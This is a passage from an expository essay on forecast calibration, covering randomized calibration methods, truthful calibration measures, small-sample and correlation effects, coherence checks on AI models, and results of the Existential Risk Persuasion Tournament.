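Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes if he chooses his forecasts partly at random. Oakes's result rules this out only for forecasters who don't randomize.

Foster published a simple method of this kind in 1999. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into, say, ten equal intervals and announces only their midpoints: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For each of these values he records how often it rained after he announced it. Every evening he does the following:

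1. If there is a value that he hasn't used yet, or whose recorded frequency lies inside its own interval, he announces it.
2. Otherwise each value is either too low or too high. The lowest can't be too high, since no frequency is below 0, and the highest can't be too low. So there must be two neighboring values of which the lower one is too low and the higher one too high. He picks one of these two at random.

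Suppose the forecaster has said 0.45 on 60 days, of which 36 were wet, and 0.55 on 50 days, of which 21 were wet. The boundary between the two intervals is 0.5, and at that rate 30 and 25 days would have been wet. There were therefore 6 wet days too many when he said 0.45 and 4 too few when he said 0.55. He chooses between the two forecasts at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to these errors, so he says 0.45 with probability 0.4 and 0.55 with probability 0.6.

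On a rainy day, the excess grows by half a day if he said 0.45, and the shortage shrinks by half a day if he said 0.55. Before that day's weather is counted, the two squared errors add up to 36 + 16 = 52. If it rains, the expected change in this sum is 0.4 × (6.5² − 6²) + 0.6 × (3.5² − 4²) = 0.25. If it stays dry, the expected change is 0.4 × (5.5² − 6²) + 0.6 × (4.5² − 4²), which is also 0.25. Whatever the weather, the expected sum of squares never grows by more than 1 a day, so the errors grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of days.

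This method limits the total calibration error, which is the sum, over all forecast values, of the gap between the actual number of wet days and the number forecast. With k intervals and T days, the errors measured from the interval boundaries add up to at most √(kT) on average, and the width of the intervals adds at most T/(2k). Setting k to about T^(1/3) minimizes the sum of these two bounds, giving 1.5 × T^(2/3). The average error per day is then at most 15 percentage points over 1,000 days and 1.5 points over a million.

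The adversary from Belot's example can no longer win if he must fix tomorrow's weather before he learns which number the forecaster picked, and if the forecaster keeps narrowing his intervals. The adversary may still know the probability of each pick. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proved that if the spacing between the possible forecasts stays fixed, some sequence of weather will repeatedly bring the average error back to a quarter of that spacing, either on the forecasts above one half or on the rest.

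T^(2/3) was the best known rate for more than two decades. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) achieved a similar rate with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629. Qiao and Valiant had shown in 2021 that no method can achieve an exponent below 0.528. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, these exponents give total errors of 10,000 for the classical rate, about 9,500 for the new one and about 1,500 for the lower limit.

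The faster methods depend on systematic hedging. Suppose first that the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. If it has rained on more than 60% of the days when he said 0.6, and today's chance is 0.4, he says 0.6 anyway, because today will probably be dry and cancel part of the old error. When he has no old error to cancel, he has to create a new one, and he chooses its direction so that he will probably get a chance to remove it later. Dai and Fishelson study this choice as a game in which one player places plus and minus signs on a board and the other tries to keep as many as possible from being erased. A theorem about two-player games then shows that some randomized forecaster does equally well without knowing the chances.

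### What proper scores and subset tests add

A proper scoring rule removes the reward for hedging. The forecaster who said 50 percent on six days when he was sure of rain added 1.5 to his total squared error, whereas saying 100 percent would have added nothing. Such a rule can also rank two forecasters, but Foster and Vohra point out in *Calibration* (2011) that it can't show whether a single forecaster is good, because the best achievable score depends on the weather. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible if rain is like a fair coin toss, but very poor if wet and dry days alternate.

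Selection rules are another safeguard, as Dawid noted in 1982. The hedger fails when a rule selects the days on which a storm was visibly approaching. A few selections may not be enough, though. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. He fails when a rule selects the days after two dry ones, which are always wet.

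Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomized forecaster can pass any list of such tests, even the infinite list of all tests a computer could carry out. Subset tests are still useful, because passing them can require the forecaster to learn real patterns. In the town with the four-day pattern, he can pass the test on days that follow two dry days only by forecasting close to 1 on those days, so he must have picked up the pattern. He began with no knowledge of the weather and got the patterns to look for from his list of tests, much as a Bayesian gets them from the hypotheses in a prior.

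A theorem that Alvaro Sandroni published in the same year is more discouraging. It concerns tests that end after a fixed number of days and give anyone who announces the true chances at least a 95 percent probability of passing, whatever those chances are. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass with the same probability by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If Nature had to reveal first how she would randomize the weather, the forecaster could announce the true chances and pass with at least 95 percent probability. Because both sides may randomize, the order of moves doesn't matter, so the forecaster must have a strategy that works equally well without the revelation.

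Foster and Vohra's survey describes several ways around this result, and each gives up one of its assumptions:

- *The forecaster's computing power is limited.* Lance Fortnow and Vohra built a test on sequences that spell out a large number followed by its factors. The test is quick to run, but an ignorant forecaster could pass it only if he could factor such numbers.
- *The weather belongs to a known class.* Al-Najjar and colleagues consider processes that a forecaster can learn from data within a finite time. He has to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies. An informed forecaster can do this, and an uninformed one can't.
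- *There is a second forecaster.* Feinberg and Stewart test each forecaster on days selected by what the other one says. In the windy town, it rains on 60 percent of the days for which the forecaster with the weather vane says 0.6. The other says 0.4 on those days and fails.

The comparison is the most practical of the three because it needs no assumption about the weather and the second forecaster determines which days to check. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that forecasters can all produce forecasts that pass even if none of them knows the truth.

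### Measures that reward honesty

Another approach is to repair the calibration score itself. The usual score counts luck as error, and counts more of it when a forecaster makes finer distinctions. It groups days by forecast, adds up the groups' absolute errors, and divides by the number of days. Suppose A always says 0.3, while B says 0.1 on 50 days and 0.5 on the other 50, and B's numbers are the true chances. A has one group, and his expected error from luck alone is 3.3 points. B has two groups, whose errors can't cancel each other, and his expected error is 4.5 points. B would therefore expect a better score if he said 0.3 every day.

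Hartline and colleagues solve this by squaring each group's error, measured in days, and adding the squares without adjusting for group size. If outcomes are independent, luck adds p(1 − p) on average for each day, where p is the true chance, so its total is the same however the forecaster groups the days. That total is 17 for A and 4.5 + 12.5 = 17 for B. Miscalibration accounts for the rest of the expected score and can only raise it, so no other forecasts can have a lower expected score than the true chances.

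Their measure divides the forecasts into only two groups, those below some boundary and the rest, and averages the result over every boundary between 0 and 1. After dividing by the square of the number of days, A and B both have an expected score of 0.0017. C, who says 0.2 and 0.7 on the same days as B, gets 0.019. If the number of days of each kind also varies by chance, A's expected score rises to 0.0021 and B's stays at 0.0017, so B's knowledge now gives him a better score than A.

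This works when the forecaster submits all his forecasts at once. With feedback, he can see how lucky he has been and adjust his later forecasts. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure that tends to zero for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones can then be perfectly truthful. In their simplest example, rain is a fair coin toss on each of the first n days and certain on the next n. If the first n days all happen to be dry, an honest forecaster will have said 0.5 on n dry days and 1 on n wet ones, which looks badly miscalibrated. If he kept saying 0.5 instead, his record would be perfectly calibrated, and any reasonable measure must score it better.

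But the chance that the first n days are all dry is only 1 in 2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for 20 days. The incentive to lie can be similarly small. Gokul and colleagues construct measures that subtract an allowance for luck from the calibration error, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. With these measures, the most a forecaster can gain by lying strategically shrinks almost exponentially as the record gets longer.

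Each proper scoring rule rewards honesty when used alone, but a measure that combines them may not. The U-calibration error, for example, takes a forecaster's worst result over all proper scoring rules. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), an honest forecaster's U-calibration error can grow like the square root of the number of days in a situation where a dishonest forecaster's stays below a fixed limit.

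## Judging calibration from few outcomes

It's hard to tell a biased forecaster from an unlucky one when there are few outcomes to judge by. The trader who corrects the newcomer's forecasts has hundreds of days of rain to learn from, but many forecasters never build up such a record. An analyst may forecast only a few elections a year, and someone who estimates the risk of nuclear war may never see an outcome in their lifetime.

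### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 20 unrelated events, and events of this kind happen 70 percent of the time. On average he will get 14 hits, while a calibrated forecaster would get 16. But even a calibrated forecaster would get 14 hits or fewer about one time in five, since the binomial probability of six or more misses is 0.196. Fourteen hits favor a rate of 0.7 over a rate of 0.8 by odds of only 1.8 to 1.

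A critic could decide beforehand to call the forecaster biased only if a calibrated forecaster would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of getting that few hits or fewer, or at most a 2.5 percent chance of getting that many or more. This is the usual test at the 5 percent level. With 20 forecasts, she would call him biased if he got 11 hits or fewer, or all 20. The biased forecaster passes this test 89 percent of the time and a calibrated forecaster passes 98 percent of the time, so she learns almost nothing from a pass.

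To have an 80 percent chance of catching him, she needs about 137 forecasts. The calculation uses the normal approximation:

1. Over n forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's frequency of hits has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/n) = 0.4/√n. The critic calls him biased if the frequency is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.8, so her lower limit is 0.8 − 0.784/√n.
2. The biased forecaster's frequency centers on 0.7, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/n) = 0.458/√n. It falls below her limit 80 percent of the time if the limit is 0.84 standard deviations above 0.7, which is 0.7 + 0.386/√n.
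3. The two expressions are equal when 0.1 = 1.17/√n, which gives n ≈ 137.

At that point she calls him biased if he has 100 hits or fewer, when a calibrated forecaster would expect about 110. The number of forecasts she needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap:

| True rate when he says 0.8 | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 137 |
| 0.75 | 528 |
| 0.78 | about 3,200 |

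These are forecasts of 0.8 only. If he also uses ten other values and she tests each of the eleven separately at the 5 percent level, she has up to a 43 percent chance of concluding that at least one is miscalibrated even if he is perfectly calibrated. She can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each value, but then she needs still more forecasts.

Few outcomes also make it hard to compare two forecasters' scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93 percent of the time. Earlier seasons had enough questions to confirm the professionals' lead when it was 11 points or more, but not when it was 8.9.

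### Why short records exaggerate calibration error

Instead of testing whether a forecaster is calibrated, a critic might measure how badly calibrated he is. The usual measure is the average size of the gaps between his forecasts and the observed frequencies. Chance adds to these gaps, so the measure tends to be too large when the record is short.

A forecaster who says 0.5 for ten independent events that each have a true probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the chance that exactly five of them happen is only about one in four. The number of hits differs from five by 1.23 on average, so the observed frequency differs from his forecast by about 0.12. Sorting 100 such forecasts into ten groups of ten would therefore give this flawless forecaster a calibration error of about 0.12. If the true probability were 0.6, the average gap would rise only to 0.147, even though every forecast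 would be ten percentage points too low.

An estimated calibration gap may be too high or too low, and these errors cancel on average. Taking the absolute value makes negative estimates positive, so the errors no longer cancel and the measured gap is too large on average. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this "folding bias" in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. If the true gap is zero, the average measured gap is about 0.8 times the standard error. The bias shrinks when the true gap is large compared with the standard error. In one of their illustrations, a true gap of 1 percentage point is measured as 2.5 points on average, and a true gap of 4.5 points is measured as 4.7.

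A medical model may be equally well calibrated for two groups of patients and still look worse calibrated for the smaller one, which could lead a hospital to conclude that the model is unfair to that group.

Their best correction estimates how large the true gaps would have to be to produce the measured ones on average. For a single group of ten events with a standard error of 0.158, a measured gap of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.18. A measured gap of 0.1 becomes zero, because a calibrated forecaster would show a gap of 0.126 on average. In their simulations, applying one such correction factor to the whole calibration curve removed the most bias, though it could make the typical estimate slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

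Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that the average absolute gap has no unbiased estimator, however many outcomes there are, so no correction can remove the bias entirely. Their proof considers a forecaster who always says 0.5 while the true rate is θ, so his calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. An estimate can depend only on the n outcomes. A particular record with j hits has probability θ^j × (1 − θ)^(n−j), so the average of any estimate is a weighted sum of such terms, which is a polynomial in θ. The graph of |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, and a polynomial's graph has no corners, so the average estimate can't equal the calibration error for every θ.

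The squared gap (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, so the proof doesn't apply to it. For a forecaster who repeats one value f, and whose events happen with an observed frequency o, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap is

(o − f)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

The second term subtracts what luck contributes on average. For the forecaster with 14 hits in 20, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.21/19 = −0.001. His true squared error is 0.01, but the amount subtracted for luck is slightly larger than the observed squared gap. An unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero because it has to average zero for a calibrated forecaster.

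For the absolute gap, Berta and colleagues propose an estimate that is too low on average instead of too high. They use part of the data to guess whether the forecasts at each value are too high or too low, and measure the gap in that direction on the rest. Luck in the first part can't inflate the result, because the second part consists of new outcomes. Suppose the first part has 20 outcomes from the forecaster who says 0.8 when the rate is 0.7. The guess is right 76 percent of the time and wrong 11 percent of the time, and otherwise the outcomes show no gap. The estimate therefore averages 0.066 instead of the true 0.1. For a calibrated forecaster it averages zero.

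They tested the method on 176 sets of predictions by machine learning models, with simulated outcomes so they knew the true error. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 percent for versions of their method. But each model had about 900 to 10,000 outcomes.

Other remedies also rely on large samples. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that certain estimates of calibration errors based on proper scoring rules have a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) constructs confidence intervals for the absolute error, but guarantees their validity only as the sample grows without limit.

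### Rare and unrepeated events

Suppose an engineer says that a new rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each launch, and the first 100 launches succeed. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of 100 successes is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03, so with a 5 percent cutoff the record is compatible with failure rates up to about 3 percent, thirty times the engineer's figure. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 launches without a failure.

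The prior's influence fades slowly here too. After 100 successes and no failures, a forecaster who began by treating every success rate as equally likely puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1 in 102, while one whose prior was equivalent to having already seen 999 successes and one failure puts it at 1 in 1,100.

A failure would be more informative than 100 successes. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 100 launches is 9.5 percent, and if it is 1 in 100, the chance is 63 percent. Seeing at least one failure therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by almost seven, while 100 successes multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by only about 2.5. But people forecast catastrophes to prevent them, so they would rather not wait for a failure to test the forecast.

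Some events happen only once. If a forecaster gives a candidate an 80 percent chance and she loses, his forecast may still have been excellent, since candidates with an 80 percent chance lose one time in five. Her loss can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. If a rival gave her a 40 percent chance, her loss triples the odds in the rival's favor.

A critic can judge whether a single forecast is calibrated only by grouping it with others. The critic could group an 80 percent election forecast with the forecaster's other election forecasts or with all his other 80 percent forecasts, and the forecaster might look calibrated in one group and biased in the other. Even if the group looks well calibrated, subset bias could have made the forecast for this election far too high.

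### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 137 forecasts assumes that the events are unrelated. If a forecaster answers 100 questions about next year's economy, a recession would determine the answers to many of them, so they provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated questions would.

Let each of n outcomes have variance v, and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of nv from the outcomes themselves and n(n − 1)ρv from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives

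variance of the average = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent outcomes has variance v/m, so the n correlated outcomes are equivalent to m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 100 questions with a correlation of 0.1, m is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding 900 more questions of the same kind raises m only to 9.9, and it can never exceed 1/ρ = 10. The critic could never reach the equivalent of 137 independent forecasts, however many of these questions she asked. If she instead asked ten questions on each of ten unrelated topics, with a correlation of 0.1 only within each topic, the 100 questions would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

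Daily rain forecasts with feedback largely avoid this problem, but questions that are open at the same time do not.

Counting trades on the same event as independent evidence can make a calibration estimate look more precise than it is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares the calibration slopes of large trades and single-contract trades on political questions in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. On the exchange Kalshi, the slopes differed by 0.53, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.75. Grouping the trades by event raised the estimate to 0.63 and widened the interval to between 0.12 and 1.80. A similar difference on the exchange Polymarket was statistically significant before the trades were grouped by market, but not after.

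### Pooling forecasters and questions

Pooling many questions is one way to get more outcomes. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million prediction-market contracts on four platforms, in twelve domains and over periods from hours to years, and finds that market probabilities were highly calibrated. Bias in the overall average would almost certainly show up in a sample this large, but pooled results can hide bias within subsets. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), more detailed analyses found systematic overestimates or underestimates in some highly consequential areas. This subset bias could be worst for the questions that a user of the forecasts cares about most.

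Pooling forecasters helps less in judging calibration when they predict the same events, because it adds forecasts without adding outcomes. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, analyzed 435,259 forecasts of only 2,018 events on the forecasting platform Metaculus. If a hundred people forecast the same 20 events and most expect more of them to happen than do, their combined record makes it no easier to tell bias from luck than one person's.

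Averaging forecasters can improve the forecasts when their errors partly cancel, but the result depends on which forecasters one includes. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI programs scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best programs were almost level with them.

### Checking consistency instead of outcomes

Checking a forecaster's answers against each other can also reveal miscalibration, without any outcomes. Suppose he gives events an average probability of 0.7 and their opposites an average of 0.5. Exactly one of each pair happens, so the true frequencies must add up to 1, but his averages add up to 1.2. His average errors on the two kinds of question therefore add up to at least 0.2, so he is miscalibrated whatever the outcomes are.

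AI models often fail such checks because they answer each question separately. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items that each had three possible labels. The sum of its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first word of its answer. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Exactly one label applies to each item, but Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so the researchers could tell that they were too high overall without knowing the correct labels.

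In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) uses this reasoning to derive lower bounds on calibration error. In his confirmatory data, the bounds for all seven pairings of an AI model with a data set were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Each one applies to a weighted average over a set of related questions, so it doesn't show which question the model gets wrong.

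Inconsistent answers can still be calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked for the probability of rain, a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is always right. When asked for the probability that it will stay dry, he says 0.5 every day. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but each day they add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Kato uses an example of this form to show that counting inconsistencies doesn't measure calibration. Inconsistencies indicate miscalibration only if they remain after suitable averaging.

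A coherent forecaster passes every check of this kind, however biased he is. The newcomer gives rain a probability of 0.6, no rain 0.4, and two wet days in a row 0.36. These answers are consistent with each other, but it rains on 80 percent of days. In the wet climate that he had considered possible, where it rains on 60 percent of days, he would settle on the same answers and be calibrated. A check that uses only his answers must give the same result in both climates, so he can't fail it in one unless a calibrated forecaster fails it in the other. Any coherent set of answers could be right in some possible world, and only outcomes can show whether that world is the actual one. Kato therefore says that a bound of zero means "not refuted."

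### From short-term questions to long-term ones

Forecasts for next year can be scored decades before forecasts for 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends running tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead and using the results to decide whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. It cites a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015, which showed that scoring can identify people who forecast much better than others. The best became known as superforecasters.

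Judging long-term forecasts by results on short-term questions assumes that the same skills matter for both and that the same people make the same kinds of error. The first assumption is largely untested. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how this success declines on other kinds of question. Errors can also persist in one group and not in another. In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting project on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023, machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

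Early results from long-range forecasts can also mislead. Suppose somebody gives 100 unrelated events a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years, and the yearly risk of each is constant. After three years, about ten of them will have happened. A critic who scores only the settled questions will find that every one of those events happened, even though the forecasts were perfect, because the questions about events that won't happen are still open.

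Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias. In the Metaculus data, only 35 of the 2,018 events were due to resolve after he collected the data, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10 percent. Lehmann says these forecasts can't be judged fairly until 2038, but that people could have checked them at any time if the survey had given a probability for each year.

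### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good test of these ideas. In 2022, it asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare the participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

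Both groups underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

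If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' joint probability for them would have been about 1 in 32,000. But the same advances in language models drove all four. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the joint probability would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent. The Olympiad question also asked for a year, so it resolved in 2025 only because an AI system had won by then. Without that question, the superforecasters' joint probability is between 0.14 and 7 percent, and the experts' is between 2 and 21 percent. The superforecasters were probably biased about AI, but the table provides much less evidence of this than four unrelated surprises would. The experts' results could be moderately bad luck.

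Forecasts of climate technology erred in the other direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts of the superforecasters and experts were $4.50 and $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 and 0.60 million, respectively. Telling these forecasters to expect more technological progress would have improved their AI forecasts and made their climate forecasts worse.

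Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

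The organizers also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 partly dependent questions measure each person's skill poorly, and noisy measurements pull correlations toward zero. But the result does mean that nobody can yet use the short-term record to choose between the low and high estimates.

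### Whether to rely on such probabilities

The best argument for using forecasts of catastrophe is that the alternatives are worse. Policymakers have to act on some view of the risk, and the tournament suggests that the median of many informed forecasts is better than a single informed guess and far better than the public's. Stating a number also lets people find out later that it was wrong, as happened with the AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which an ensemble of AI models continually estimates catastrophic risks, on the grounds that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy.

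That accuracy comes mostly from questions that resolve soon. The institute explains that its simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who expects little to change will usually score well over two or three years. That expectation fails when a catastrophe happens, so a good short-term score may be weak evidence about whether someone's estimate of its probability is too low.

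The superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to distrust their low estimates of AI risk in particular. This doesn't prove that the estimates are too low, because benchmark scores don't show whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, or by how much.

Estimates still differ widely. The institute cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent, and expert forecasts that put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These estimates concern different events, but suppose two people gave probabilities of 2 and 25 percent to the same catastrophe by 2050. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift toward the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.98/0.75, or about 1.3, so even a quarter of a century without a catastrophe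 would do little to settle their disagreement. We would still have to judge the two estimates mainly by the arguments behind them, and a policy that makes sense at both 2 and 25 percent is safer than one that depends on either estimate being calibrated.
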